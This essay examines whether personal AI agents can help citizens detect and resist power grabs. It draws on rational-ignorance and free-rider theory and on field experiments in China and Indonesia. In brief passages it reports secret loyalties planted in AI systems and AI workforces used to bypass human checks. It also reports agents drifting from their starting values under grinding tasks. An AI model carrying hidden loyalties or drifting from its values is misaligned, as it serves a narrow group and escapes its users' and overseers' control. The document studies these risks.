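# Can Distributed Public Vigilance Check the Concentration of AI Power?

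## What is the claim that personal AI will let citizens check concentrated power?

Concentration of AI power means that a few people, companies or governments gain control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and what it makes possible. Parts of the industry are already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. One cause is that developers make AI systems more capable largely by using more data, computing power and electricity. Computers have become smaller and more widely owned since the 1970s, but Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that the strongest AI systems keep growing and sit in ever larger data centers that few can afford.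 Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for a later stage, in which AI lets a small group disempower most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. The fear is largely that this check could disappear. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company warns that AI systems could remove the check by doing those people's work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry about leaders who command loyal AI workforces, plant secret loyalties in AI systems or keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could also lose influence without any plot, as machines gradually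 replace them in the economy, the state and culture. Nobody knows how likely any of this is. The pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. That figure relies on gut estimates, and most of the risk it covers involves a head of government.

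Some technologists and political scientists think AI can also be the remedy for concentrated power, provided that everyone has it. They propose personal AI, which works for one individual and can be anything from a chatbot that answers questions to an agent that acts unprompted. Such agents are already on sale to the public. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists six, including Muse, Dots and Copilot. Proponents hope personal AI will strengthen public vigilance, which means ordinary citizens watching those who hold power and being ready to act on what they find. Citizens would watch for power grabs, which are attempts to gain or keep power by escaping the rules and people that should limit it, whether suddenly or step by step. To distinguish a power grab from ordinary ambition, Anthropic suggests asking whether someone gained power by a fair process,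 whether they did so openly, and whether elections, courts or a free press still constrain that power. By these tests, a company that wins customers with a better product is not grabbing power, but a government that ignores court rulings is.

### Superintelligence for everyone

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes the broadest version of the claim in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026. He expects everyone to have an agent that understands their goals and works for them around the clock, and he expects safety to come from the balance of power among these people. He argues that any single superintelligence would have to rank some people's values above others', so better engineering could never make it benevolent to everyone. In his view, competing interests have to restrain each other, as they do in democratic government. Axios' *Zuckerberg*,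 a news report based partly on an interview with him, says centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks that others raise.

Zuckerberg supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, she would have an unfair advantage in court even when she was wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, her advantage would vanish, and he expects that justice would become fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other. He makes the same argument about computer security. One person with superintelligent hacking ability could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that ability, the people who run those systems could use it to find and fix the weaknesses. He then extends the argument to politics, saying that empowered people check one another as well as businesses and governments.

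That last step gets a single sentence, and the thought experiments do not explain it either. A lawsuit has a plaintiff with a grievance, a judge who must rule and officers who enforce the ruling. The owner of a computer has her own reasons to repair it. But a president who escapes a constitutional limit may harm everyone too slightly for anyone to sue, and he may command the officers who would enforce a ruling against him.

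Zuckerberg expects law enforcement and the military to run the same models as citizens with more computing power, and in some cases to have more advanced models. He wants this because it helps them contain criminals and terrorists, but it also leaves citizens outmatched by the government they are supposed to check. He sees a similar problem with AI developers, since a self-improving system using a fraction of the world's computing power could become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, other developers and cloud companies build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing most of it to individuals' goals. The balance of power would then depend on those companies keeping that commitment.

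OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has adopted a similar position. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), promises to resist a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and contrasts it with one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. He wants everyone to have access to AI, but he also adds an important requirement that key decisions about it go through democratic processes, so that AI companies do not make them alone. He says OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for resilience against new dangers.

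### Delegates that watch and bargain

Neither executive explains how citizens would keep watch. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, does so in *Building Political Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay from his research lab, Free Systems. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see reality more clearly, understand tradeoffs, contest power and act. He divides the work into three layers.

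The information layer makes people better informed. Hall compares AI to the printing press, except that AI makes analysis as well as text easier to produce. He cites Snyder and Strömberg's study of American newspapers, which found that where coverage was more intensive, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and legislators worked harder. Yet he concedes that AI systems give slanted answers on contested issues and rely on poor sources. His lab found that in Japan, models steered left-wing voters toward the Communist Party, apparently because the models had access to plenty of material from the party's own website and very little from established newspapers.

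Monitoring belongs to the representation layer. Politicians can drift from their voters' wishes because voters lack the time to monitor them. Hall would give each person an automated delegate that follows city council and school board meetings, flags decisions that affect her, files comments on proposed regulations and tracks her representatives between elections. The idea also has backers outside the AI companies. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt published by AI Frontiers, goes further and describes a proxy that would cast its user's votes in real time.

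Hall's own experiments give reasons for caution. When he gave agents repetitive, grinding tasks, they more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. He calls this shift away from their starting values preference drift. An AI adviser on shareholder votes matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes to a proposal's wording easily flipped its recommendation. He also concedes that the companies that build the models, not the voters, control the delegates.

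The governance layer concerns the rules for those companies. Several have published principles or "constitutions" for their models, but each company writes, interprets and enforces its own document and can change it at any time. Hall wants binding limits, perhaps negotiated at a constitutional convention. He suggests that a company could accept outside reviewers with the authority to halt its work, provided its competitors accept them too. He admits that companies have weak incentives to agree. Government threats, competitive advantage and public demand might each push them, but he thinks none of these is strong enough alone. AI agents can't be left to design the rules either. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern itself, it expanded its constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done.

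These are large concessions. Hall reasonably expects research to reduce the technical problem of a delegate that drifts or is tricked, but improving the delegate won't supply the missing rules, which are a political problem. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 451*, his newsletter on AI research, also takes the essay to mean that the benefits will require deliberate work on institutions, including regulations that make AI companies more transparent.

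Hall's delegate mostly reports to one person. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, adds a way for agents to combine. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. It is usually hard, because the people affected have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Agents could make this drastically easier. If a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting the pollution. Krier would also automate audits of public spending and look for signs that an industry has captured its regulator.

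He acknowledges that deals need courts to enforce them, and that no outside court can enforce a deal with the sovereign, who can always go back on it. He replies that public records make such a betrayal politically damaging and that automated audits strengthen the institutions that restrain rulers. Both help against ordinary corruption but are weaker against a power grab, because records deter a government only while people can still punish it, and a government that has escaped its limits can switch off the audits. The residents' coalition has bargaining power because somebody upholds the residents' right to refuse.

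Nearly all of these proponents have a stake in the matter. Zuckerberg writes that Meta is the company mainly building superintelligence for individuals while most rivals build for institutions, so the balance of power will favor individuals if Meta's principles lead. His political conclusion therefore also promotes his product. OpenAI sells personal AI, and Krier's employer develops it. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, a16z crypto and Forum AI, and states that his writing is independent of it. These interests matter most when proponents assume that handing out a product disperses power. Two researchers in Singapore dispute that assumption in the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, arguing that a company that distributes AI can expand what its users can do while strengthening its own position. Colville likewise warns that a monopoly or a small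 group of companies could come to dominate personal agents.

### Six conditions

The claim depends on several things going right in turn. Suppose a president quietly uses a software contract to make the AI systems that run the national police obey only his office. For personal AI to help citizens stop him, six conditions have to hold.

1. The abuse leaves visible traces. The contract, a budget line or a changed chain of command has to exist somewhere that people outside the president's circle can reach.
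2. Someone looks. A citizen, or an agent acting for her, has to read that contract among thousands of dull ones.
3. The alarm is accurate and believed. If agents also flag hundreds of harmless contracts, or the president's denial sounds just as plausible, the warning is lost.
4. Citizens care enough to punish. Some will like the president's policies, or fear his opponents more than they fear him.
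5. They can act together. Someone who would gladly join a strike of a million people may go to work if she expects to be the only one missing.
6. Their action still costs the power holder something. In other words, it has to amount to a sanction: a cost that others impose on a power holder for an abuse, such as a lost election, a court order, a strike or a refusal to obey.

Detection requires traces, watching and a credible alarm, while resistance requires people to care, act together and impose a sanction. AI is much better suited to detection, which consists largely of reading, comparing and noticing what has changed. One good detector can also serve a whole country, because everyone can use a finding once somebody publishes it. Resistance, by contrast, needs many people, each of whom may risk losing a job or going to prison, and institutions that respond to them.

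AI might even weaken resistance while it improves detection. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, warns that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if people no longer had valuable labor to withhold. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, says in an interview written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that a group with vast AI workforces might bypass them. Elections could continue without mattering much, and citizens might be well aware of this.

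The chance that a power grab meets a sanction is the chance that citizens detect it multiplied by the chance that they then resist effectively. Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 40% and 50%, which gives a 20% chance of a sanction. If AI raises detection to 90% but automation cuts effective resistance to 20%, the chance of a sanction falls to 18%, even though citizens know far more about what their rulers are doing. Better detection can also make resistance more effective, because a warning that everyone hears may help people act at the same time. It may also deter a ruler from trying, but only if he believes that exposure would have consequences.

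## Why do most people pay little attention to those in power, and does AI change that?

Someone has to be watching to catch a power grab, and most people follow politics only now and then. The best-known explanation comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1957), who argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that ignorance of politics is the sensible choice for most individuals, because learning takes time and one person's vote almost never decides who governs. Economists call this rational ignorance.

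Downs started from a rule that economists apply to any decision, which is to acquire information only if the expected return exceeds the cost. For a citizen deciding whether to pay attention to those in power, the rule becomes

p × B > C

where p is the chance that her attention changes the outcome, B is what she gains if it does, and C is what the attention costs her.

### One cent's worth of attention

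Suppose a citizen would lose $100,000 over her lifetime if a president escaped the limits on his power, and her attention has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing it. Her attention is then worth $100,000 divided by ten million, or one cent, to her. If she values her time at $20 an hour, an hour of reading about the president's contracts costs her 2,000 times that. An AI summary that takes one minute to read lowers the cost to 33 cents, which is still 33 times the benefit. To be worth her time, the reading could take no more than 1.8 seconds, about as long as a glance at a notification.

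A larger stake doesn't change much. If she would lose $1 million, her attention is worth ten cents, or 18 seconds of her time. Downs likewise concluded that voters can expect to gain almost nothing from being informed, however large the loss from a bad government, because each has only a tiny chance of casting the deciding vote.

Downs was writing about ordinary politics, however, and his model excludes power grabs by assuming that election winners never use their office to stop the losers from competing next time. If voters miss a power grab, they may not be able to correct the mistake at the next election, as they could if they had misjudged a tax policy. The possibility of a power grab also weakens a shortcut that Downs thought busy voters could rely on, which is to judge parties by their general ideology instead of studying every issue. In his account, the shortcut works because a party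 that strays too far from its ideology loses voters' trust and then their votes. But voters may learn little from a party's ideology about whether it will leave office when it loses, and a party that no longer has to win votes has less reason to fear losing them.

Downs also pointed out that even free information takes time to absorb. AI can find a contract, compare it with earlier ones and explain the unusual clause, which once took an expert days. But the citizen still has to read the explanation and decide what to make of it, and that can take more time than she can spare.

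He made an exception for what people pick up without trying, such as from small talk with friends, a newspaper in the barber shop or the radio on the way to work. This takes no extra time, because they would be chatting, waiting or driving anyway. AI could add to what people learn this way. An assistant that someone uses to plan her commute might mention that the city council is about to vote on closing her bus line. Default-on monitoring, which runs for a person unless she switches it off, could also fit the exception, provided that it almost never interrupts her. But even a perfect monitor leaves a purely selfish citizen with little reason to respond. When her agent warns her of a real power grab, her own chance of stopping it is still one in ten million, so the expected benefit to her is too small to justify spending even a minute reading the warning.

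Some people have good reasons to be well informed. Downs listed people who enjoy following politics, expect an extremely close election, want to influence other people's votes or lobby the government. Influence over others matters most for public vigilance, because it can greatly raise p. If a journalist's readers make her 10,000 times more likely than an ordinary citizen to affect the outcome, the same $100,000 stake makes her attention worth $100, or five hours of her time. An ordinary citizen could also publish an important discovery, but she usually can't expect many people to read it.

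Downs thought that most people would benefit if the whole electorate were well informed, but that each does better by leaving the effort to others. Governments solve similar problems by compulsion, as when they tax everyone for national defense. He saw no way to compel people to become politically informed, because officials would struggle to measure their knowledge, nobody agrees on how much each citizen should have, and people would resent the intrusion. He wrote that the most democracies had done was to make young people take courses in subjects such as civics and history.

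### Citizens who care about other people

Downs's citizen considers only her own gains and losses. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan asked what happens if she also cares about everyone else. If stopping the president would be worth $100 to each of 100 million other people, the total benefit would be $10 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of securing it would be worth $1,000. At $20 an hour, that justifies 50 hours of attention. If she cares about a stranger only a tenth as much as about herself, it still justifies five hours.

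The argument works in a country of any size. One of the three authors explains why in Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008): the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, while the total benefit to society is proportional to the population. Call the number of people N, the chance of being decisive k/N and the average benefit to each person b. The expected benefit to others is then

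(k/N) × (b × N) = k × b

and N drops out. In the example k is 10 and b is $100, which again gives $1,000. If the population doubles, her chance of being decisive halves but twice as many people benefit. Her private stake has no such protection, because nothing offsets the falling chance, and in a large country it shrinks to almost nothing. The authors also describe a force that keeps turnout from collapsing. When fewer people vote, a tie becomes more likely, so each remaining vote is worth more.

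This explains why anyone votes in a large country better than it explains why anyone would study politics first. Information only has value if it might change what a person does. If moving her vote to the better candidate is worth $1,000, and a voter thinks an evening of reading has a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing that, the reading is worth $10. A loyal party supporter will put the chance close to zero. Someone can therefore vote in every election out of concern for her country and still have no good reason to learn much about the candidates. If she believes plenty of others are already watching the government, she has even less reason to do so herself.

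AI could make it worthwhile for ordinary people to watch those in power, provided enough of its alerts are genuine. Suppose a citizen values her time at $20 an hour, and her attention is worth $1,000 in a year when somebody attempts a power grab and nothing in other years. If the chance of an attempt is 1% a year, keeping watch is worth $10 a year to her, or half an hour of her time. An hour a week would cost her more than $1,000 a year, so she sensibly doesn't do it. Now suppose an AI agent reads everything for her and alerts her only when it finds something serious. She then spends time only on alerts, and an hour on a genuine one costs her $20 and is worth $1,000. But if only one alert in 10,000 is genuine, each is worth ten cents on average, and she should ignore them all.

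On these assumptions, AI is most helpful to people who already care about the public good but don't have time to monitor those in power. It does much less for people who care only about themselves.

### Comfortable beliefs

As Naked Capitalism notes, the benefit that voters expect for society can determine their votes even when they are wrong about it. A citizen who sincerely believes that the president is saving the country may think that his escape from constitutional limits would benefit 100 million people. The same calculation that makes resisting him worth her effort could then lead her to help him.

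The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), gives a reason to expect such mistakes to be common. He thinks people care about what they believe as well as what they own. They may like to believe that their party is honest or that foreigners are to blame for lost jobs. In private life, a false belief often hurts the person who holds it. A shopkeeper who refuses to believe that her prices are too high will lose customers. Her false beliefs about politics do her almost no harm, because her vote almost never changes the result. Caplan uses the term "rational irrationality" for this tendency to relax standards of reasoning where being wrong does little harm to the person who is wrong, even though everyone is harmed when millions of people do it.

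Downs's ignorant voters and Caplan's irrational ones can look alike in a survey, but making information easier to get should affect them differently. Voters who are merely ignorant make mistakes in all directions, and in a large electorate many of these cancel out, so the majority can still choose reasonably well. They should also welcome a fact that takes no effort to learn. Caplan expects voters' mistakes to lean the same way, because many people find the same beliefs attractive, so the mistakes don't cancel out. He would also expect voters to avoid an unwelcome fact or explain it away. If an agent tells a supporter of the president about a contract that puts the police's AI systems under his personal control, she can ask it for the best argument in favor of the contract and stop reading there.

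Both theories are probably right about some people some of the time. Caplan's is the more serious problem for proponents of personal AI, since AI makes both facts and excuses easier to find. But his theory is also about incentives, and it implies that people will reason more carefully when mistakes hurt them. Researchers can test how people respond when they are rewarded for accuracy.

### Paying people to know more

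In *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, Prior and Lupia tested whether ordinary surveys make Americans look more ignorant than they are. In the last weeks of the 2004 presidential campaign, 1,220 people in a nationally representative sample answered 14 questions online. Most concerned campaign issues, such as the poverty rate, the Senate vote authorizing war in Iraq and the candidates' positions on tax cuts. The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. Two groups had a minute for each question, and the other two had 24 hours to answer all the questions, which gave them time to look things up. In each pair, one group earned $1 per correct answer and the other received no payment for correct answers.

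| Conditions | Average correct answers out of 14 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| One minute per question, no payment | 4.5 | |
| One minute per question, $1 per correct answer | 5.0 | 11% |
| 24 hours for all questions, no payment | 5.4 | 18% |
| 24 hours for all questions, $1 per correct answer | 5.6 | 24% |

The offer of a dollar can't give anyone new knowledge in one minute, so people in the second group must have already known more than they usually bother to recall. The gains from extra time show that people can also find political facts when they have the chance. In the first group, 28% of people got fewer than three answers right, compared with 15% of those who were given extra time and paid. Prior and Lupia conclude that standard surveys underestimate people's ability to make informed decisions. This is a fair point, since an official or a professor would also look up a statistic before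 using it.

The results are less encouraging for public vigilance than for survey research. Even with a day to search and a reward for succeeding, the average person answered only 40% of the questions correctly. Extra time alone barely helped people who followed politics most of the time, raising their average score from 6.2 correct answers to 6.3. It helped people with a moderate interest much more, raising their average from 3.9 to 5.3. Among people who followed politics only now and then, or hardly at all, extra time raised the average from 3.5 to 4.2, a difference that could have been chance. Time and payment together raised it to 4.6, which was a statistically significant increase.

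AI gives people something like the extra time in this experiment, since a question that took 20 minutes to research in 2004 may now take seconds. But the researchers chose the questions and put them to people who had agreed to answer. A citizen watching for a power grab has to think of the question herself or rely on someone or something else to raise it.

Caplan was not persuaded. In *How Egalitarianism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he treats this work as part of a campaign by Lupia to debunk political scientists' consensus that voters know very little. The experiment does not settle their disagreement. Few people take comfort in a wrong figure for the poverty rate or the length of a senator's term, so most of its questions measure ignorance more than the attachment to false beliefs that worries Caplan.

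### Free access that few people used

A field experiment in China comes closer to what proponents of personal AI have in mind, because it gave people a tool and recorded what they did with it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 university students in late 2015 in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign websites. They set aside the 331 who already used software to get around the censorship and gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools, which normally cost $25 a month. Setting it up took less than a minute, and it ran by default whenever a student went online.

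Only 55% of the students who received the tool and nothing else activated it, even after repeated reminders. They hadn't overlooked the offer, since 86% of students given a free account with a Chinese video streaming service, at the same time and through the same channels, activated it within a week. Students who activated the anti-censorship tool spent their time on sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook. Fewer than 5% of its active users regularly visited foreign news sites, and the others showed no sign of discovering them over the following months.

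Neither fear nor satisfaction with the government explains this inattention well. When Chen and Yang asked students directly at the start, about 69% said they did not completely trust the central government. A more anonymous method produced almost the same figure, which suggests that few were hiding their views. Most of these students had doubts about their government and a free, fast way to investigate them, but did not use it.

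The researchers also sent some randomly chosen students newsletters for two months, introducing blocked news sites and explaining that they often covered sensitive events differently from Chinese media. The students hardly responded. Over the next two months the researchers gave them four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find within a couple of minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Average reading time among students who had activated the tool rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

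The students could earn at most $10 each from the quizzes, but they kept reading after the payments stopped. Across everyone with free access, including those who never switched it on, encouragement raised later reading of the *Times* by an average of 3.4 minutes a week. Paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on the site. Reading also rose when there was more to learn. In the week that journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, encouraged students spent 157% more time on the site than usual. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of them paid to renew it.

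This result complicates the theory of rational ignorance. Downs's rule depends on what a person expects to gain from information, but she can't know what an article is worth before she has read anything like it. The students seem to have underestimated the value of uncensored news until a small payment led them to try it. Yang suggests in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that growing up with a blocked internet had kept their interest low, and he concludes that people need to be told where to look. His experiment suggests that this isn't enough, because the newsletters that told students where to look had little effect and it took the quizzes to get them to go there.

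The experiment also gives some evidence against a strong version of Caplan's view. Students who read the news became more pessimistic about China's economy and more skeptical of its government, rather than simply dismissing what they read. They were also 42.4% more likely to know about protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center. But most of them already had doubts about the government, so the news may have been less uncomfortable for them than for the government's loyal supporters. Their new knowledge also made them more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

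Students passed on only a little of what they learned. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used these figures in a simple model of the student population, which predicted that giving many more students free access would not spread sensitive news widely, but giving every student both access and encouragement would eventually inform almost all of them. This suggests that giving everyone a capable personal AI assistant could achieve very little unless something also gets them to use it for politics.

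Elite students in Beijing are an unusual group, and the researchers warn that other Chinese citizens might respond more or less strongly. Voters in a country with a free press already know where to find criticism of their government, so they may have less to discover. The tool also gave students access to foreign news without sending them any. An agent that told students about one censored event relevant to their own lives might have done better than newsletters about websites. Nobody tested this, and since the students ignored the newsletters, they might have ignored the agent's messages too.

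### Who asks AI about politics?

About half of American adults say they use chatbots (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*), and use is growing (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Far fewer plan to use them to learn about candidates.

Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports on a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said they were very unlikely to, while 68% expected to use news articles and 62% to talk with friends, family or colleagues. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), based on a March survey of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% said they would be uncomfortable letting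 a chatbot help them decide whom to vote for.

These numbers could rise quickly. Caucus AI points out that only 4% of American voters looked for political information online in 1996, but 18% did so in 2000 and 29% in 2004. The internet made political information far easier to get over those years. Yet Prior and Lupia's respondents averaged 4.5 correct answers out of 14 in 2004, so wider use won't necessarily make the public much more knowledgeable.

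AI would matter more for public vigilance if it reached people who previously ignored politics. The evidence on whether it does is thin and somewhat mixed. In the Change Research poll, voters undecided about which party to support for Congress were less likely to plan on using a chatbot (9%) than those who had chosen the Democrats (15%) or the Republicans (17%). The undecided voters were also less likely to use each of the other sources in the survey. This suggests that chatbots mostly attract people who would have looked for information anyway. The evidence is indirect, since someone can follow politics closely and still be undecided, or ignore it and always vote for the same party.

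Differences by age, however, suggest that AI may be reaching some people whom newspapers miss. Young Americans tend to follow politics less closely than older ones, and 21% of voters under 35 expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. But 69% of the same young voters expected to rely on social media, and it is unclear how many of the chatbot users would otherwise have learned nothing.

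AI may reach more inattentive people when they aren't looking for it. In the same poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often places an AI summary above its results. Caucus AI doesn't know how many political searches produce one. Such a summary is close to the free information Downs described, because the reader sees it while doing something she would have done anyway. But she still has to search for the candidate, and a search for his tax policy won't tell her that he has quietly changed who commands the police.

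Learning about candidates before an election is also different from monitoring officials after it. In Verasight's survey, 24% of adults used chatbots to check something they had seen or heard, 23% to learn more about a current issue, and only 13% to make sense of events from the past week.

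## Will anyone do the watching if everyone can leave it to others?

Personal AI could make it much easier to monitor those in power, but citizens would still have a reason to leave the work to one another. If one person discovers that the president has taken personal control of the police's AI systems, and her discovery leads to his defeat, everyone benefits, including people who did no monitoring. Economists call it free-riding when people enjoy a shared benefit but leave the work of providing it to others.

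The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that free-riding keeps most large groups from pursuing their common interests, even if every member is rational and they all agree on what to do. Many social scientists had assumed that people who want the same thing will organize to get it. But a farmer who wants higher crop prices gains from a successful lobbying campaign whether or not she pays for it, and her own dues are too small to affect the result. Each farmer therefore does better by keeping her money.

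Olson's argument covers any benefit that a group can't feasibly withhold from some members once others have it. Protection from a power grab is a clear example, because a country can't preserve free elections only for the citizens who kept watch. Olson's most striking evidence was that no major state in modern history had been able to support itself through voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism and provide law and order that everyone needs. He also considered the objection that a member might keep paying for fear that others would stop if she did. He answered that in a large group, one person stopping makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody has a reason to follow.

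Olson thought that large groups need either compulsion or a separate reward that goes only to contributors. Small groups sometimes manage without these, though they usually stop short of what would be best for them. By this reasoning, public vigilance in a country of 100 million people looks hopeless, but Olson was mostly concerned with efforts such as lobbying. There, each person's contribution is a tiny part of what the group needs, whereas a single careful reader might be enough to discover an incriminating contract.

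### When one watcher is enough

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) analyzed situations in which one volunteer can provide a benefit for a whole group. In the version that fits public vigilance, N citizens each decide whether to watch the president without knowing what the others will do. Each gains b if at least one person watches, and each person who watches loses c, which is less than b. Everyone would therefore prefer that somebody else watch, but would rather watch than have nobody do it.

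The citizens could rely on one particular person to watch. She would keep watching because she knows nobody else will, and the others would have no reason to join her. But millions of strangers may have no way to agree on who she should be. If they are all in the same position and reason alike, each will watch with the same probability, and nobody can do better by changing her own. Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

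Let q be the probability that a citizen does not watch. If she watches, she gets b − c for certain. If she doesn't, she gets b unless all N − 1 other citizens also fail to watch, which happens with probability q^(N−1). These two options must be equally good for her, since otherwise she would always choose the better one. This means that

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

which simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, or q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N citizens fail to watch is q^N, so

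probability that nobody watches = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table gives the results when watching costs a tenth of what each person stands to gain, and when it costs a thousandth.

| Number of citizens | Chance that a given citizen watches (c/b = 0.1) | Chance that nobody watches (c/b = 0.1) | Chance that nobody watches (c/b = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 0.05% |
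| 1 million | 0.00023% | almost 10% | almost 0.1% |

A larger group is more likely to have nobody watching, because each member's greater tendency to leave it to others outweighs the advantage of having more people. But the chance that nobody watches never rises above c/b, however large the group. With a million citizens and a c/b of 0.1, 2.3 people watch on average, and about one time in ten nobody does.

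Even so, in equilibrium a citizen gains nothing from having a million potential helpers. On average she gets b − c, the same as if she did the job herself. Diekmann connected this to "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists Darley and Latané used to explain why bystanders may leave an emergency to one another.

AI could greatly reduce c, the cost of watching. Suppose each citizen would lose $100,000 if the president succeeded, and reading the government's contracts takes 500 hours a year. At $20 an hour, the reading costs $10,000, a tenth of what each citizen would lose. If an AI agent does most of the reading and leaves its user five hours of work, the cost falls to $100, a thousandth of the loss. The chance that nobody in a large country is watching then falls from about 10% to about 0.1%.

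This is probably the best theoretical argument for AI-assisted detection, because it doesn't depend on most people becoming interested in politics. Even if citizens checked on their government as rarely as the students in Beijing visited foreign news sites, there would be far more watchers than this model requires.

### What the model leaves out

The $100,000 figure is too high, however, because watching only benefits a citizen if someone attempts a power grab and the discovery helps to stop it. If the chance of an attempt is 1% a year and discovery would stop half of all attempts, her expected gain is $500 a year. Without AI, watching costs her $10,000, so nobody does it. With AI it costs $100, and the chance that nobody watches falls to about 20%. That is a large improvement but still far above 0.1%, which she would have to watch for no more than 90 seconds a year to reach. If discovery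 would stop only one attempt in 20, her expected gain falls to $50, and she won't spend even $100 on watching. People therefore have less reason to look for abuses if they doubt that anyone could stop the abuses they find.

Concern for others, however, makes it much more likely that someone watches, because a citizen who gives some weight to the gains of 100 million other people has a much larger b. People also volunteer more often in laboratory experiments than the equilibrium predicts, and *Let George Do It*, a paper on the same dilemma, points out that many large social groups have overcome free-riding. Theory alone therefore can't settle how many citizens would watch.

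AI also reduces only some of the costs of watching. It can save a police officer hours of reading, but she may still lose her job if she reports what her superiors have done. If fear of retaliation accounts for most of c, saving reading time barely changes the ratio.

The model also assumes that a watcher always notices the abuse and that everyone then benefits. If a million citizens rely on the same AI model and it misses a cleverly worded clause, they will all miss it, and adding another million who use that model won't help. One person may discover what a president has done, but stopping him usually takes many people, which brings back Olson's problem.

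### Villagers and auditors in Indonesia

Experiments on corruption and poor public services offer some evidence on whether people keep watch when others can do it for them. The stakes are far lower than in a power grab, but researchers can measure the results. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money, typically about $8,800. Officials could steal some of it by billing for gravel that never arrived or for the wages of people who had worked for free. After construction, Olken's team dug holes in the roads to measure the materials and checked local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost. He then compared these estimates with what the villages said they had spent. On average, about 24% of the money was missing.

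Before construction began, Olken randomly chose some villages and told them that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, up from the usual 4% chance. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. In a separate test, he tried to increase public participation in the meetings where officials account for their spending. Villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited, and village heads can invite mostly their supporters, so Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed in some villages. In others, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form, and his staff summarized the replies at the meeting.

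The threat of an audit reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. Olken's invitations alone brought about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of roughly 40%, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. But where Olken encouraged participation, missing spending fell by only about two or three percentage points, a difference that could have been chance.

These averages combine very different results for wages and materials. The invitations reduced missing spending on labor by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on materials, which made up most of the cost. A worker who exposed the theft of her wages might get her money back, but one who exposed the theft of gravel would share the benefit of a better road with the whole village. Olken concludes that free-riding probably explains the difference. The effect on wages was also smaller where more of the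 workers came from other villages and so couldn't attend the meetings, although he considers this result speculative.

Alternatively, villagers may have been able to see who had received wages but not how much gravel was missing. Olken doubts this, because villagers' suspicions of corruption matched overpricing of materials better than they matched missing wages. But almost all of the missing money came from inflated quantities, which the suspicions didn't match. So villagers may have lacked both the incentive and the information to stop this theft. AI could help provide the information, for instance by estimating from photographs how much gravel had arrived.

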